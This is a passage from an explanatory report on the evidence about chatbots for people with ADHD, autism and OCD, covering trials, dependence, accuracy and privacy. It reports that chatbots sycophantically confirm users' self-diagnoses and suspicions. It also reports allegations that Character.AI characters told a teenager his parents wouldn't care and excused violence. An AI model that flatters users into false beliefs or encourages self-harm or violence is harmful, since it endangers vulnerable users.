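- 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them.
- 43 used neither and only answered the questionnaires.

On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot (effect size 0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44). Both differences were statistically significant, although the ChatGPT comparison was exploratory and had no correction for multiple tests. Both were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers usually regard as noticeable to a patient. Anxiety, well-being and scores on a second depression scale, which includes how far depression interferes with life, did not improve significantly in either chatbot group.

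ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, but the two may not be equivalent. The estimated difference on the main depression scale was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either one. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and having depression was not a requirement for taking part.

A meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. The average effect size was 0.30, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.59. For depression alone, it was 0.49. The effect on anxiety was 0.43 but too uncertain to rule out chance, and the effects on low mood and stress were smaller and also uncertain.

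The effect varied widely between trials, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that in a new, similar setting it could be anywhere from a large harm (−0.85) to a very large benefit (1.67). One reason is that the trials tested very different things. Besides Therabot, they included a 20-minute chat with the companion app Replika, an English-speaking course, and information for patients about to have an anaesthetic. The researchers judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. The total of 6,314 participants must count some people more than once, because all 26 studies in the wider review had only 5,469 between them.

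A second meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 31 trials, mostly with participants aged 15 to 39. Chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 on average, and the benefit was larger for people with a diagnosis or raised symptoms than for others. Most of the chatbots followed scripts, and only three were generative. The generative chatbots had the largest average effect on distress, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to be significant.

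### Why waiting lists flatter a treatment

Much of the apparent benefit depends on what the comparison group gets. Suppose 200 people with depression join a trial, and half get a chatbot while the other half join a waiting list. Over two months, everyone improves by 4 points because bad spells tend to pass. Randomisation deals with this because the improvement affects both groups equally.

Other influences affect only one group. People with the chatbot expect it to help, get regular reminders, and set aside time to think about their problems. Suppose this adds 2 points to their improvement, as it would with almost any program. People on the waiting list get none of this, and some may be disappointed or put off looking for other help because they know the chatbot is coming. Suppose that reduces their improvement by 1 point. If both groups would otherwise improve by 4 points, and the chatbot's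 conversation adds only 1 more, the chatbot group improves by 7 points and the waiting-list group by 3. The researchers would report a 4-point benefit. If the other group had received a decent self-help book with the same reminders, the researchers would have reported a 1-point benefit.

Those numbers are invented, but Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in real trials. Chatbots did significantly better than no treatment or simple information, but not significantly better than an active alternative such as usual treatment. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for generative chatbots, but it was small and could easily be due to chance. They had fewer trials, and they counted routine care and continued school support as active treatment, though some participants may have received very little of either.

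The attexis trial has a milder version of this problem. The comparison group kept their usual care but knew they would not get the program until the study ended. The Bonn and Korean trials were harder tests because their comparison groups got an app or a book.

Comparing a chatbot with nothing can't show that its replies were what helped, but the comparison can still be useful. Someone who can't afford a therapist and won't read a book might reasonably care about the full 4 points, including the part that comes from feeling looked after.

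*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial in which 160 American adults used Woebot for two weeks. About half had a version with generative elements and half had the scripted version. Neither they nor the researchers knew who had which, so any difference between the groups would probably come from the generative elements. But the trial was about safety and user experience, and two weeks is very short for measuring whether people get better.

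### Why Therabot's results don't apply to ChatGPT

Therabot's developers trained it to deliver a particular therapy, and during the trial, staff read its messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its human supervision together. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack is using a chatbot without Therabot's training, and no researcher will read the conversation.

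The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial is only somewhat closer to ordinary use. The researchers told this group to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes, as if it were a therapy chatbot, and emailed all participants reminders about the study twice a week. Even so, only 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine conversations, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions. Keeping to a schedule takes planning and memory, so people with ADHD might complete fewer sessions, but we can't tell from this trial because the researchers did not report who had ADHD.

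People with ADHD also tend to use ChatGPT more for practical tasks than for emotional support. If someone asks for the first step of an expenses claim, for example, a depression score would not show whether they submitted the claim on time. None of the trials of generative chatbots in adults measured that kind of benefit.

Kuta's participants used versions of GPT-4o in late 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, which might be more helpful or more likely to flatter users.

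### Who the researchers left out

Trials can only show what happens to the people in them, and researchers turned away many of the people most likely to need help:

| Program | People excluded | Separate results reported for |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn chatbot | Psychosis, severe mood disorder, moderate to severe substance use disorder, antisocial personality disorder | No subgroups |
| attexis | Any history of severe mood disorder, psychosis, autism, borderline or antisocial personality disorder, substance use disorder or suicidality | Sex, medication, psychotherapy, changes in treatment |
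| Therabot | Active suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis | Depression, anxiety, eating-disorder risk |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Anyone in psychiatric treatment | No subgroups |

The attexis trial excluded autistic people, which matters a lot for ADHD because many people have both conditions. It would have excluded the autistic students in Zhu and colleagues' design sessions, and probably some of the students with bipolar disorder.

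The trial included people with milder conditions alongside ADHD. At the start, 27% of participants had major depression and 12% had social anxiety disorder. The program worked about equally well for men and women, and for people with and without medication or psychotherapy. D'Amelio and colleagues do not list separate results for people with depression or anxiety, or for people who are mainly inattentive rather than hyperactive. Comparing subgroups also takes far more participants than estimating an overall average, so the trial may have been too small to detect differences between them.

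The participants were also unusual in that more than half had a university degree, 71% were women and 93% were White. The 21 people who did not complete the three-month survey had more severe ADHD symptoms at the start than those who did. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for the missing answers but could not find out how those people were doing.

Screening people out is often the right decision. Kuta excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress or a bad reaction, and an ethics committee would worry about giving an untested chatbot to someone with mania. The Bonn, attexis and ChatGPT trials all reported no harm, but only among people the researchers had already selected as lower risk. ChatGPT does not ask new users whether they have ever had psychosis or been suicidal, so its users include the kinds of people these trials left out.

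## What can go wrong when someone with ADHD relies on a chatbot?

People with ADHD may find it hard to stop using a chatbot, lose skills by letting it do tasks for them, get wrong information about diagnosis or medication, or reveal more than they meant to. Each risk has a plausible link to ADHD, but few studies have looked at people with the condition. Most of the evidence comes from students in general or from older technologies such as games and social media. The main argument for accepting some risk is that going without support also harms people with ADHD, and human help is scarce.

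### Finding it hard to stop

Many people with ADHD describe hyperfocus, in which they become absorbed in something interesting for a long time and find it hard to stop. A chatbot could easily prolong it, because it answers at once, every answer is new and there is always another question to ask. Someone who opens ChatGPT at 11 pm to ask whether coffee causes headaches might still be reading about the history of the coffee trade at 2 am.

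In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who reported addictive chatbot use. Some described an "epistemic rabbit hole", which is compulsive, open-ended questioning that damages the person's well-being or gets in the way of their responsibilities. One user felt that chatbots had harmed their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube because the variety of new responses was unmatched. Only 13 entries fitted this pattern, compared with 125 about fictional role-play and 86 about attachment to a chatbot companion. The paper does not report how many of the 13 came from people with ADHD.

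*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as a pattern in which someone struggles to control their use of AI and the rest of their life suffers as a result. Heavy use alone does not meet this definition. For example, spending two hours a day on ChatGPT is not problematic for someone who plans her work with it and then closes it, but it is for someone who has tried to cut down, hides his use from his partner and sleeps too little.

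Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining any of them. This makes it hard to compare estimates of how common the problem is. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, cites rates of 17% among Chinese adolescents in one survey, 24% a semester later, and 33% among undergraduates in a Zimbabwean study. He also notes that neither of the main psychiatric manuals recognises a disorder of chatbot use.

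Vasiliu counted at least seven questionnaires for measuring the problem. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements on topics such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, lost sleep and turning to it to relieve anxiety. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) suggest that clinicians could use another questionnaire, which includes "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI" and "I feel unsettled or distracted when I cannot use generative AI". A person with ADHD might agree with both because trouble finishing work and distraction are part of the condition. So higher scores among people with ADHD would not prove that they had less control over their chatbot use.

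### Motives, impulsivity and ADHD symptoms

To see what came before problematic use, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 American adults in 2024, after a five-week experiment on chatbot use, and again a year later. In the first survey, participants reported why they used AI: to get things done, for entertainment, for company or to escape from stress. The second included ten statements about problematic use, scored from 1 to 5.

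The average score for problematic use was only 1.62, and seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had given any escape or social motive for using AI scored about half a point higher a year later than those who had given none. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. Even among people with practical motives, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link.

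That is mildly reassuring for someone who mainly wants help with an expenses claim, as many people with ADHD do. The risk may rise if the conversation moves from the claim to their shame about not having done it. But the 77% is probably too high, because Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, with questionnaires that overlap. Turning to AI for relief from anxiety counts towards both.

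The study did not analyse ADHD, but it did measure impulsivity, which had almost no correlation with later problematic use (0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). However, the 35 people who dropped out before the second survey were more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition (74% compared with 47%). The study may therefore have lost some of the people most at risk.

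No published study appears to have measured both ADHD symptoms and problematic chatbot use. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey in which children who used generative AI more also had more attention problems, but it surveyed them only once. The closest study of problematic use is *ADHD symptoms and problematic digital media use in emerging adults* (2026), which covered social media and gaming in 111 young adults, 84% of them women. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Cognitive deficits underlying ADHD do not explain the link* that people with more ADHD symptoms were more prone to problematic use of both. The researchers tested whether weak inhibition, sensitivity to reward or a poor sense of time explained the link, and none did. A sample of 111 can miss a modest effect, but the result does not support the idea that instant rewards are what draw people with ADHD into problematic use.

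### Is "chatbot addiction" a sound idea?

Some psychologists doubt that chatbots are addictive. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, point out that researchers modelled ChatGPT addiction scales on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which the research doesn't provide. Without that evidence, the label could lead to unnecessary treatment for a habit that helps people. Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reached a similar view in a later review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

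Shen and colleagues offer the Reddit posts they collected as evidence of real harm. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 63 described conflict with other tasks. But they searched for posts about addiction, so their data can't show how common such trouble is. Together with the low scores in Suh and colleagues' survey, the posts suggest a real problem that affects a small minority of users.

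The critics' caution matters for ADHD because someone who consults a chatbot thirty times a day to get from one task to the next may be coping well, and an app that cut her off for heavy use would take away her support. But the harm of unsupported ADHD doesn't justify the use of a man who is still asking a chatbot about coffee at 2 am, because that use is now part of the reason he is late for work.

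### When support replaces practice

Using something outside your head to reduce mental effort, such as a shopping list, is called cognitive offloading. People may offload so much to chatbots that they lose the ability to do the tasks themselves. Dagnino and colleagues found converging evidence of this in studies of people who rely on AI for thinking, including worse performance when the AI is unavailable. They also cite research in which students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. Suh and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains from AI hid a gradual loss of expertise. None of these findings is about planning a day or about people with ADHD specifically.

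People with ADHD often need to offload more mental work than others do, and in some cases this compensates for a problem that practice would not fix, as glasses do. The NeuroNation MED trial suggested that attention-training exercises do little for adults with ADHD, so someone who has a chatbot keep track of a long document probably isn't giving up useful training. Coping strategies like those in attexis seem more teachable, so a chatbot that always splits tasks into steps may keep its user from practising a strategy they could have learned.

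If the man with the overdue expenses claim asks ChatGPT for the first step every month, he may file every claim on time, which is a real benefit. Whether he has also learned to start without it will only be clear on a day when ChatGPT is down. He might have picked up the habit of emptying his coat and bag onto the table, or he might be as stuck as before. If he wants to learn, he could propose the first step himself and ask the chatbot only whether it is small enough.

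Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen (2025) interviewed 20 students with ADHD at Swiss universities for *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies*. One student would rather have an AI tutor estimate how much work each topic involves than give him a fixed timetable, because he struggles to follow timetables. Other students worried that an AI text editor might hold back their writing skills.

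The risk is probably greater for teenagers, who are still learning to plan. *Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork* reports that, among pupils who used AI, those who had more trouble with executive function found it more useful, particularly for completing assignments. The researchers could not tell whether AI was helping these pupils with work they had begun or doing all of it for them. Nagata and colleagues advise teenagers with such difficulties to treat AI as a supplement to their own thinking and to question and cross-check its answers. That advice is sound, but following it takes a lot of effort, as checking a summary does.

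### Depending on something that works

Dependence is also difficult to judge from outside. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, bases its ratings of dependence on distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable, not on heavy use. That is sensible for most users, but someone with ADHD might show the same signs after losing a useful aid, as a short-sighted person would without glasses. It would therefore also help to know how they managed before they had the chatbot.

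*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a user with ADHD who admits to "a kind of dependency" on ChatGPT for sorting out scattered thoughts and explaining them to others. The user had been "going through life unassisted" and felt that they overwhelmed other people, so ChatGPT was helping with something that had never gone well. By contrast, a participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who feel dependent on AI, had handed over a skill to a chatbot, which wrote large parts of code that they used to write themselves.

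The argument that a chatbot is better than leaving ADHD unsupported is strongest when the realistic alternative is a claim that never gets filed, because the user loses no practice by asking for help. It is weaker when the chatbot replaces a coach, therapy or a teacher who would have taught the skill. It also doesn't address the risk that the support will suddenly change. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* describes another user, recovering from childhood trauma, who lost an entire support system when an update altered ChatGPT's responses. People who rely on a chatbot to get through the day would benefit from keeping a written copy of the prompts and routines that work.

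### Wrong answers about diagnosis and medication

Turan and Bilgiç (2026), in *Accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses to parent and patient inquiries*, collected 88 common questions about ADHD from search engines, parents' forums and professional organisations. They put each one to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, twice in separate chats. Two child psychiatrists rated the answers independently:

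| Rating | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive and correct | 52 | 59.1% |
| Incomplete | 24 | 27.3% |
| Mixed or potentially misleading | 12 | 13.6% |
| Inaccurate | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4o did best on basic facts, with 66.7% of 30 questions answered fully correctly, and worst on treatment and medication, with 47.6% of 21. With so few questions, the gap could be chance. The psychiatrists also agreed only moderately with each other. Still, an incomplete answer matters more when it is about medication. A reply that explains how stimulants improve concentration but leaves out the need to check blood pressure could mislead someone with a heart condition, even if every statement in it were true.

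Chatbots may do worse in real conversations than in this test. Turan and Bilgiç asked general questions, whereas a worried adult is more likely to write, "I lose my keys, I can't sit through meetings and my sister has ADHD. I've got it too, haven't I?" Poor sleep, anxiety and depression can also cause forgetfulness and poor concentration, but a sycophantic chatbot might agree that the person has ADHD. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right. Those experiments were about arguments between people, so a similar effect on self-diagnosis is an inference.

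No comparable test of a newer model on ADHD questions seems to be available, and GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to how current chatbots would answer. Turan and Bilgiç also did not compare GPT-4o with the other sources people use. Of the 20 students Pierrès and colleagues interviewed, 18 had looked for information about ADHD online and 11 had found some on social media, which first made some of them think they might have ADHD. A chatbot that is right most of the time could be better than a stranger's video, and it could help someone decide to ask for an assessment. That is a good reason to use one to learn about ADHD while waiting to see a specialist, but not to change a dose. A pharmacist can advise on a dose change much sooner than a psychiatrist can.

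### Telling a chatbot too much

Impulsivity and strong emotion could lead people with ADHD to share things they would normally keep private. After a row with her manager, a woman might paste in a whole email thread, including her diagnosis, her medication and a colleague's medical problem. She can delete the chat the next morning, but she may not know whether the company has kept a copy. Nagata and colleagues warn that AI companies may store what people type or use it for other purposes, and they recommend setting limits on what to share. Someone with ADHD should probably set those limits while calm, because holding back in the moment is hard. No study appears to have tested whether people with ADHD overshare more than others.

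The evidence on deliberate disclosure is better. Pierrès and colleagues asked their 20 students about two imaginary university tools, an AI tutor and an early warning system that uses data such as grades and clicks on course pages to predict who might fail.

Fourteen students would tell the tutor about their ADHD, mostly so it could adapt to them, for example with more reminders or a more flexible schedule. Thirteen would tell the early warning system, hoping for more accurate predictions or better help. Seven would not, mainly because they feared bias or saw no point. One student said she always does everything at the last second, so the system would keep sending her warnings that would only add to her stress.

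Students were most wary of lecturers seeing their data, because a lecturer who knew about their ADHD might grade them differently. Those who had already told their university were more willing to tell either tool. The answers were hypothetical and came from 20 people, only one of whom had actually told an AI system they had ADHD. Many also expected a university to protect their data better than a private company would, so their answers may not apply to ChatGPT.

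Hiding ADHD also has drawbacks, since students who don't disclose it to their university can miss out on extra exam time or a quiet room. Fourteen of the students had hidden theirs in some situations, often to avoid a bad reaction. A chatbot offers some help without the awkward conversation, though it can't grant extra time. It also rarely needs to know the diagnosis. "Give me one step at a time and keep it short" may work better than "I have ADHD" because it describes what the user needs. Some students who would not tell the tutor about their ADHD gave a similar reason, saying that ADHD affects everyone differently, so the label would reveal little about how they learn.

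## How do the benefits and risks differ for autistic people?

Autistic people get much of the same practical help from chatbots as people with ADHD do, but they also use them heavily to work out what other people mean and to make their own messages sound acceptable. This can save someone an hour of worry over an email, but it can also become a kind of masking that the chatbot does for them. Most of the evidence comes from adults' posts and interviews. The most alarming questions about autistic teenagers came from a widely reported lawsuit, which ended without a ruling on what had happened.

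### What autistic users write about ChatGPT

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that contained "ChatGPT" and a term such as "autistic" or "Asperger's". They found 6,013 posts, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out news articles, hypotheticals and posts by people who did not identify themselves as autistic, which left 3,984. As a check, two researchers labelled 162 random posts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which were relevant. Ma and colleagues do not report how many relevant posts the model removed by mistake.

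The first author read the remaining posts, dropped some that were really about other people ("my husband is autistic") and attached short labels, called codes, to passages about benefits or risks. The team sorted the codes into seven themes:

| Theme | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translating between autistic and non-autistic communication | 86 | 36% of benefits |
| Offloading tasks | 58 | 24% of benefits |
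| Exploring or confirming an autistic identity | 50 | 21% of benefits |
| Calming down without being judged | 45 | 19% of benefits |
| Reinforced false beliefs | 18 | 36% of risks |
| Automated masking | 16 | 32% of risks |
| Conflict with ethical convictions | 16 | 32% of risks |

There are almost five times as many codes for benefits as for risks, but the codes don't measure severity or how likely ChatGPT is to help or harm. Nearly 4,000 posts produced only 289 codes. Nobody checked the posters' diagnoses, and an AI may have written or edited some of the posts. Ma and colleagues, who call the work preliminary, also point out that the posters are probably fluent, comfortable with technology and unlike autistic people who don't speak or who need a lot of daily support.

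Autistic people's accounts of offloading tasks closely resemble those from people with ADHD, and some posters had both conditions. One, who had "task paralysis", typed in everything they had to do and asked ChatGPT to put it in order.

Posters also turned to ChatGPT when they were in acute distress. One told it that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, and said the reply helped. Others liked that they did not have to mask with ChatGPT. They could answer matter-of-factly without offending anyone, or repeat an anxious question without wearing out a friend.

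In one post about identity, a person first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, which led them to seek an assessment, and they got a professional diagnosis a year later. Another person used ChatGPT for the assessment itself. They had it write a questionnaire based on psychiatric criteria and concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic.

### Being agreed with

That second story also illustrates the most common risk in the table. Ma and colleagues call it "delusional thinking", but much of what they describe is self-diagnosis and obsessive medical research, which are very different from psychosis. They propose sycophancy as the cause. In an extreme example, one poster got ChatGPT to agree that it was itself "autism-adjacent".

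The same weakness affects translation. Suppose a woman's sister texts, "Fine, do what you want," and the woman asks ChatGPT whether this is permission or anger. A careful reply would give both readings and suggest that she ask her sister. If she writes instead, "My sister is manipulating me again, isn't she?", a sycophantic reply might agree, based on five words and one side of the story. Some posters did use ChatGPT to detect "subtle gaslighting", and one said it helped them tell reality from distortion. It may have, but nobody else had seen the messages to check ChatGPT's reading.

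Ma and colleagues argue that autistic users are at particular risk because they may take a sympathetic reply as confirmation of fact. But in several of the posts the researchers quote, autistic users warn each other that ChatGPT agrees with everyone and is a bad way to diagnose anything, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that autistic users are more easily misled than others.

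Ma and colleagues link the ethical conflict over using AI to a strong sense of justice among autistic people. Some posters objected to AI's environmental impact or its use of other people's work, and at least one gave it up for those reasons despite accepting that it made life easier. Plenty of people who aren't autistic have the same objections, but someone who relies on ChatGPT to get through a working day loses more by acting on them.

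### One email, softened

Autistic people usually mask in real time, suppressing their natural reactions and watching how they come across while trying to follow the conversation. In writing, a chatbot can do much of this for them.

One poster gave an example from their job. The email they wanted to send began, "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week." They also wanted to complain that the colleague had only said something vague about "later" while the system's users were furious. In ChatGPT's version, the poster said that their part of the system was working correctly, given the settings it was receiving, and continued, "I'll need you to take the lead on resolving it."

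The second email is less likely to start a quarrel. It is also firmer about who has to act, which the angry draft never quite says. The writer didn't have to spend half an hour guessing which words would sound rude. But the polite version, at least as quoted, leaves out the three earlier messages and the furious users. A manager who later asked why the problem took so long would need those facts.

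Suppose this person uses ChatGPT to soften every email for six months. Colleagues become friendlier, which is a gain, especially for someone who has lost jobs over their tone. The person could conclude that they have found a useful tool, or that people like them only when ChatGPT rewrites what they say. They start running two-line replies through it as well. Then a colleague phones, finds them much blunter than their emails, and asks whether something is wrong.

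The six months are invented, but another poster described a similar outcome. They found ChatGPT so helpful that they came to feel unable to send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were talking to people through them, and said it was "not genuine and felt like the ultimate masking". We can't tell from sixteen codes how often this happens.

### Whose job is it to adapt?

The case for letting a chatbot soften an autistic person's emails is that autistic people already have to do this work. In 2012, the researcher Damian Milton described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other but autistic people usually have to make up the difference. While that remains true, letting software do the work is better than doing it by hand and being exhausted. People who aren't autistic also ask colleagues to tone down angry emails, and nobody thinks they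 have lost their identity.

The argument against using a chatbot to edit messages is that it pulls every one towards the same professional norm, whereas a friend edits only some of them and knows the writer. A person who repeatedly gets the same correction could reasonably start to believe it. Ma and colleagues cite research by Park and others on a "bias paradox", in which a model sounds inclusive while still treating non-autistic manners as the correct ones. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether models advise people to mask.

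A chatbot that softens messages gives a person an extra option, for example when writing to a difficult client, as long as they could still send their own draft to a friend. Someone who no longer dares to send anything unedited has fewer options than before. It may help to ask the chatbot for less, for example "Tell me if anything here could read as an insult, but don't rewrite it." The writer then decides whether to change the sentence, and the message keeps its facts and the writer's voice.

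Ma and colleagues would like chatbots to explain autistic writing to its readers, for example with a label saying that directness signals honesty and not aggression. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand autistic expression and how their own behaviour affects the exchange. Shifting the effort to non-autistic people is fairer than expecting autistic people to keep softening their messages, but it depends on colleagues wanting to learn. A label on an email could also reveal that the sender is autistic, which many people prefer to keep from their employer.

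Another of Ma and colleagues' proposals, making users outline a task before the chatbot will help with it, seems less promising as a way to prevent dependence. One poster in their study valued ChatGPT because they no longer had to worry about "the 'starting' or the structuring". A compulsory outline would bring that obstacle back for people who get stuck there. An optional outline would do less harm.

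### Advice for autistic employees

In 2024, JiWoong Jang and colleagues studied autistic workers who sought advice about communicating at work from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The workers preferred its advice to a human's, but a specialist judged some of the chatbot's advice to be poor. Later papers give slightly different reasons for the preference: Carik and colleagues mention its immediate answers and lack of judgement, *NeuroBridge* adds privacy, and *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* refers to its step-by-step approach and neutral tone.

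Both sides could be right, because they were judging different things. Suppose a worker asks how to handle a manager who gives vague instructions, and a chatbot suggests a courteous email listing each unclear point. The worker gets a complete answer without having to admit the difficulty to anyone. A specialist might see that the manager would take the list as a complaint and that a short conversation would be safer. But a specialist's idea of good advice may itself amount to "act less autistic". Knowing who was right would require finding out what happened after people followed the advice.

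The workers' reasons apply better to current chatbots than the specialist's verdict on a 2024 chatbot does. Current chatbots are still available at midnight and don't repeat conversations to the workers' colleagues.

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines how language models' advice changes when users mention that they are autistic, with a focus on stereotypes. It combines a large test of models with interviews with 11 autistic people. The interviewer, who is autistic and told participants so, showed them how the models' answers changed when a request for advice, such as one about a relationship, disclosed autism, then asked whether they would disclose it themselves and how that should affect the advice. A person who mentions autism to get clearer instructions could get advice based on a stereotype. As with ADHD, it may be safer to ask for literal language or concrete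 steps without mentioning the diagnosis.

### Companion chatbots and autistic teenagers

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend, romantic partner or celebrity, and people talk to it for the relationship. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, users choose from many characters or make their own.

The qualities autistic adults like in ChatGPT could make a companion chatbot especially attractive to an autistic teenager who finds school friendships tiring. It doesn't get bored, take offence or leave them out to spend time with other friends, which may comfort a teenager who is being bullied. But a companion that adores its user offers little practice at disagreeing, dealing with misunderstandings and making up, which are all part of friendship. Some Reddit users in Carik and colleagues' study worried that dependence on AI would weaken their social skills and their connections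 with people.

Isolation, like anxiety, can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it, so the purpose of the conversation may be a better guide to harm than how lonely the user is. Carik and colleagues mention an autistic college student who used ChatGPT to rehearse disagreements with her roommates. She felt more independent because she didn't have to turn to her parents every time. She was preparing to talk to other people, whereas a teenager who talks to a character every evening instead of answering a classmate's message is replacing that contact, though he may enjoy it just as much.

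### The Texas lawsuit

In December 2024, a Texas mother known in court papers as A.F. sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google over harm to her autistic son, J.F., then 17. A second family joined the suit on behalf of an 11-year-old girl. The account below is A.F.'s, from the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), and no court has tested it.

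A.F. alleges that J.F. downloaded the app at 15, around April 2023, without his parents' knowledge. They had set his phone to block anything rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store at the time. He had been doing well and was homeschooled after his school failed to follow his special education plan. Within months, according to his mother, he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun having panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He became violent when she took his phone. She found the chats in November 2023.

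In one excerpt in the complaint, a character said it had harmed itself. When J.F. said he planned to show his own injuries to his parents, another character told him they didn't "sound like the type of people to care". A.F. also alleges that a chatbot presented killing his parents as an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. But one character made him promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline.

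The excerpts, if accurate, show replies that no teenager should get. It is harder to establish whether the replies caused J.F.'s decline. His parents recovered only a fraction of the conversations, and he might have spent more time with the characters because he was already becoming unwell. The chats could also have worsened a crisis that began for other reasons. The complaint focuses more on his age than on his autism, so it is weak evidence that autistic teenagers are at greater risk than other teenagers.

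A.F. told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her son was living in a residential treatment centre (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). She also said the company had forced the family into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, under terms that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. A month later, a magistrate judge let the claims of one of the two children return to court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

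The case never reached trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several others, on terms that were not immediately available. In a joint statement with the families' lawyers, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court records, lists the Texas case as dismissed with prejudice on 21 October 2026, so the families cannot bring the same claims again. The docket shows no ruling on whether the allegations were true.

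The company had filed for bankruptcy protection nine days earlier. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and the company is still operating while it looks for a buyer. In October 2025 it had announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The ban covers both a 16-year-old who used a character to practise asking a classmate to lunch and one who had stopped speaking to his family, though either could ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character.

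## Why can a comforting reply harm someone with OCD, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder?

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and some anxiety disorders, a reassuring answer eases a doubt for a few minutes, but it can strengthen the underlying fear and makes the person more likely to ask again. A chatbot will usually keep answering. Research on families supports this account, but the evidence that chatbots have the same effect consists mostly of case reports, interviews and forum posts. In eating disorders, the harm more often comes from advice and praise that would suit most other people.

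### The reassurance cycle

People with OCD have obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts, images or urges that keep returning and cause distress, and compulsions, which are things they do to get rid of that distress. OCD affects about 2% of US adults, and an estimated 57% of people with it get no treatment, according to *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum* (2025). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, just as hand-washing can. Nearly half of people with OCD seek reassurance, mostly about harm they fear they have caused or will cause, according to a 2012 study cited in *Untouched* (2025).

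Suppose a woman with OCD feels a bump while driving home.

1. A doubt arrives uninvited: she may have hit someone.
2. She can't dismiss it, so she asks her husband, "I'd have noticed, wouldn't I?"
3. He says of course she would, and she feels better at once.
4. The relief teaches her that asking works. She doesn't find out that the doubt would have faded without an answer.
5. Soon she sees a gap in what he said. He wasn't in the car, so how could he know? She asks again, or drives back to look.

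Psychologists call the fourth step negative reinforcement, meaning a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Negative reinforcement is also why kind relatives can make OCD worse. When they answer the repeated questions, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well, according to Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*.

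### Why therapists hold back the answer

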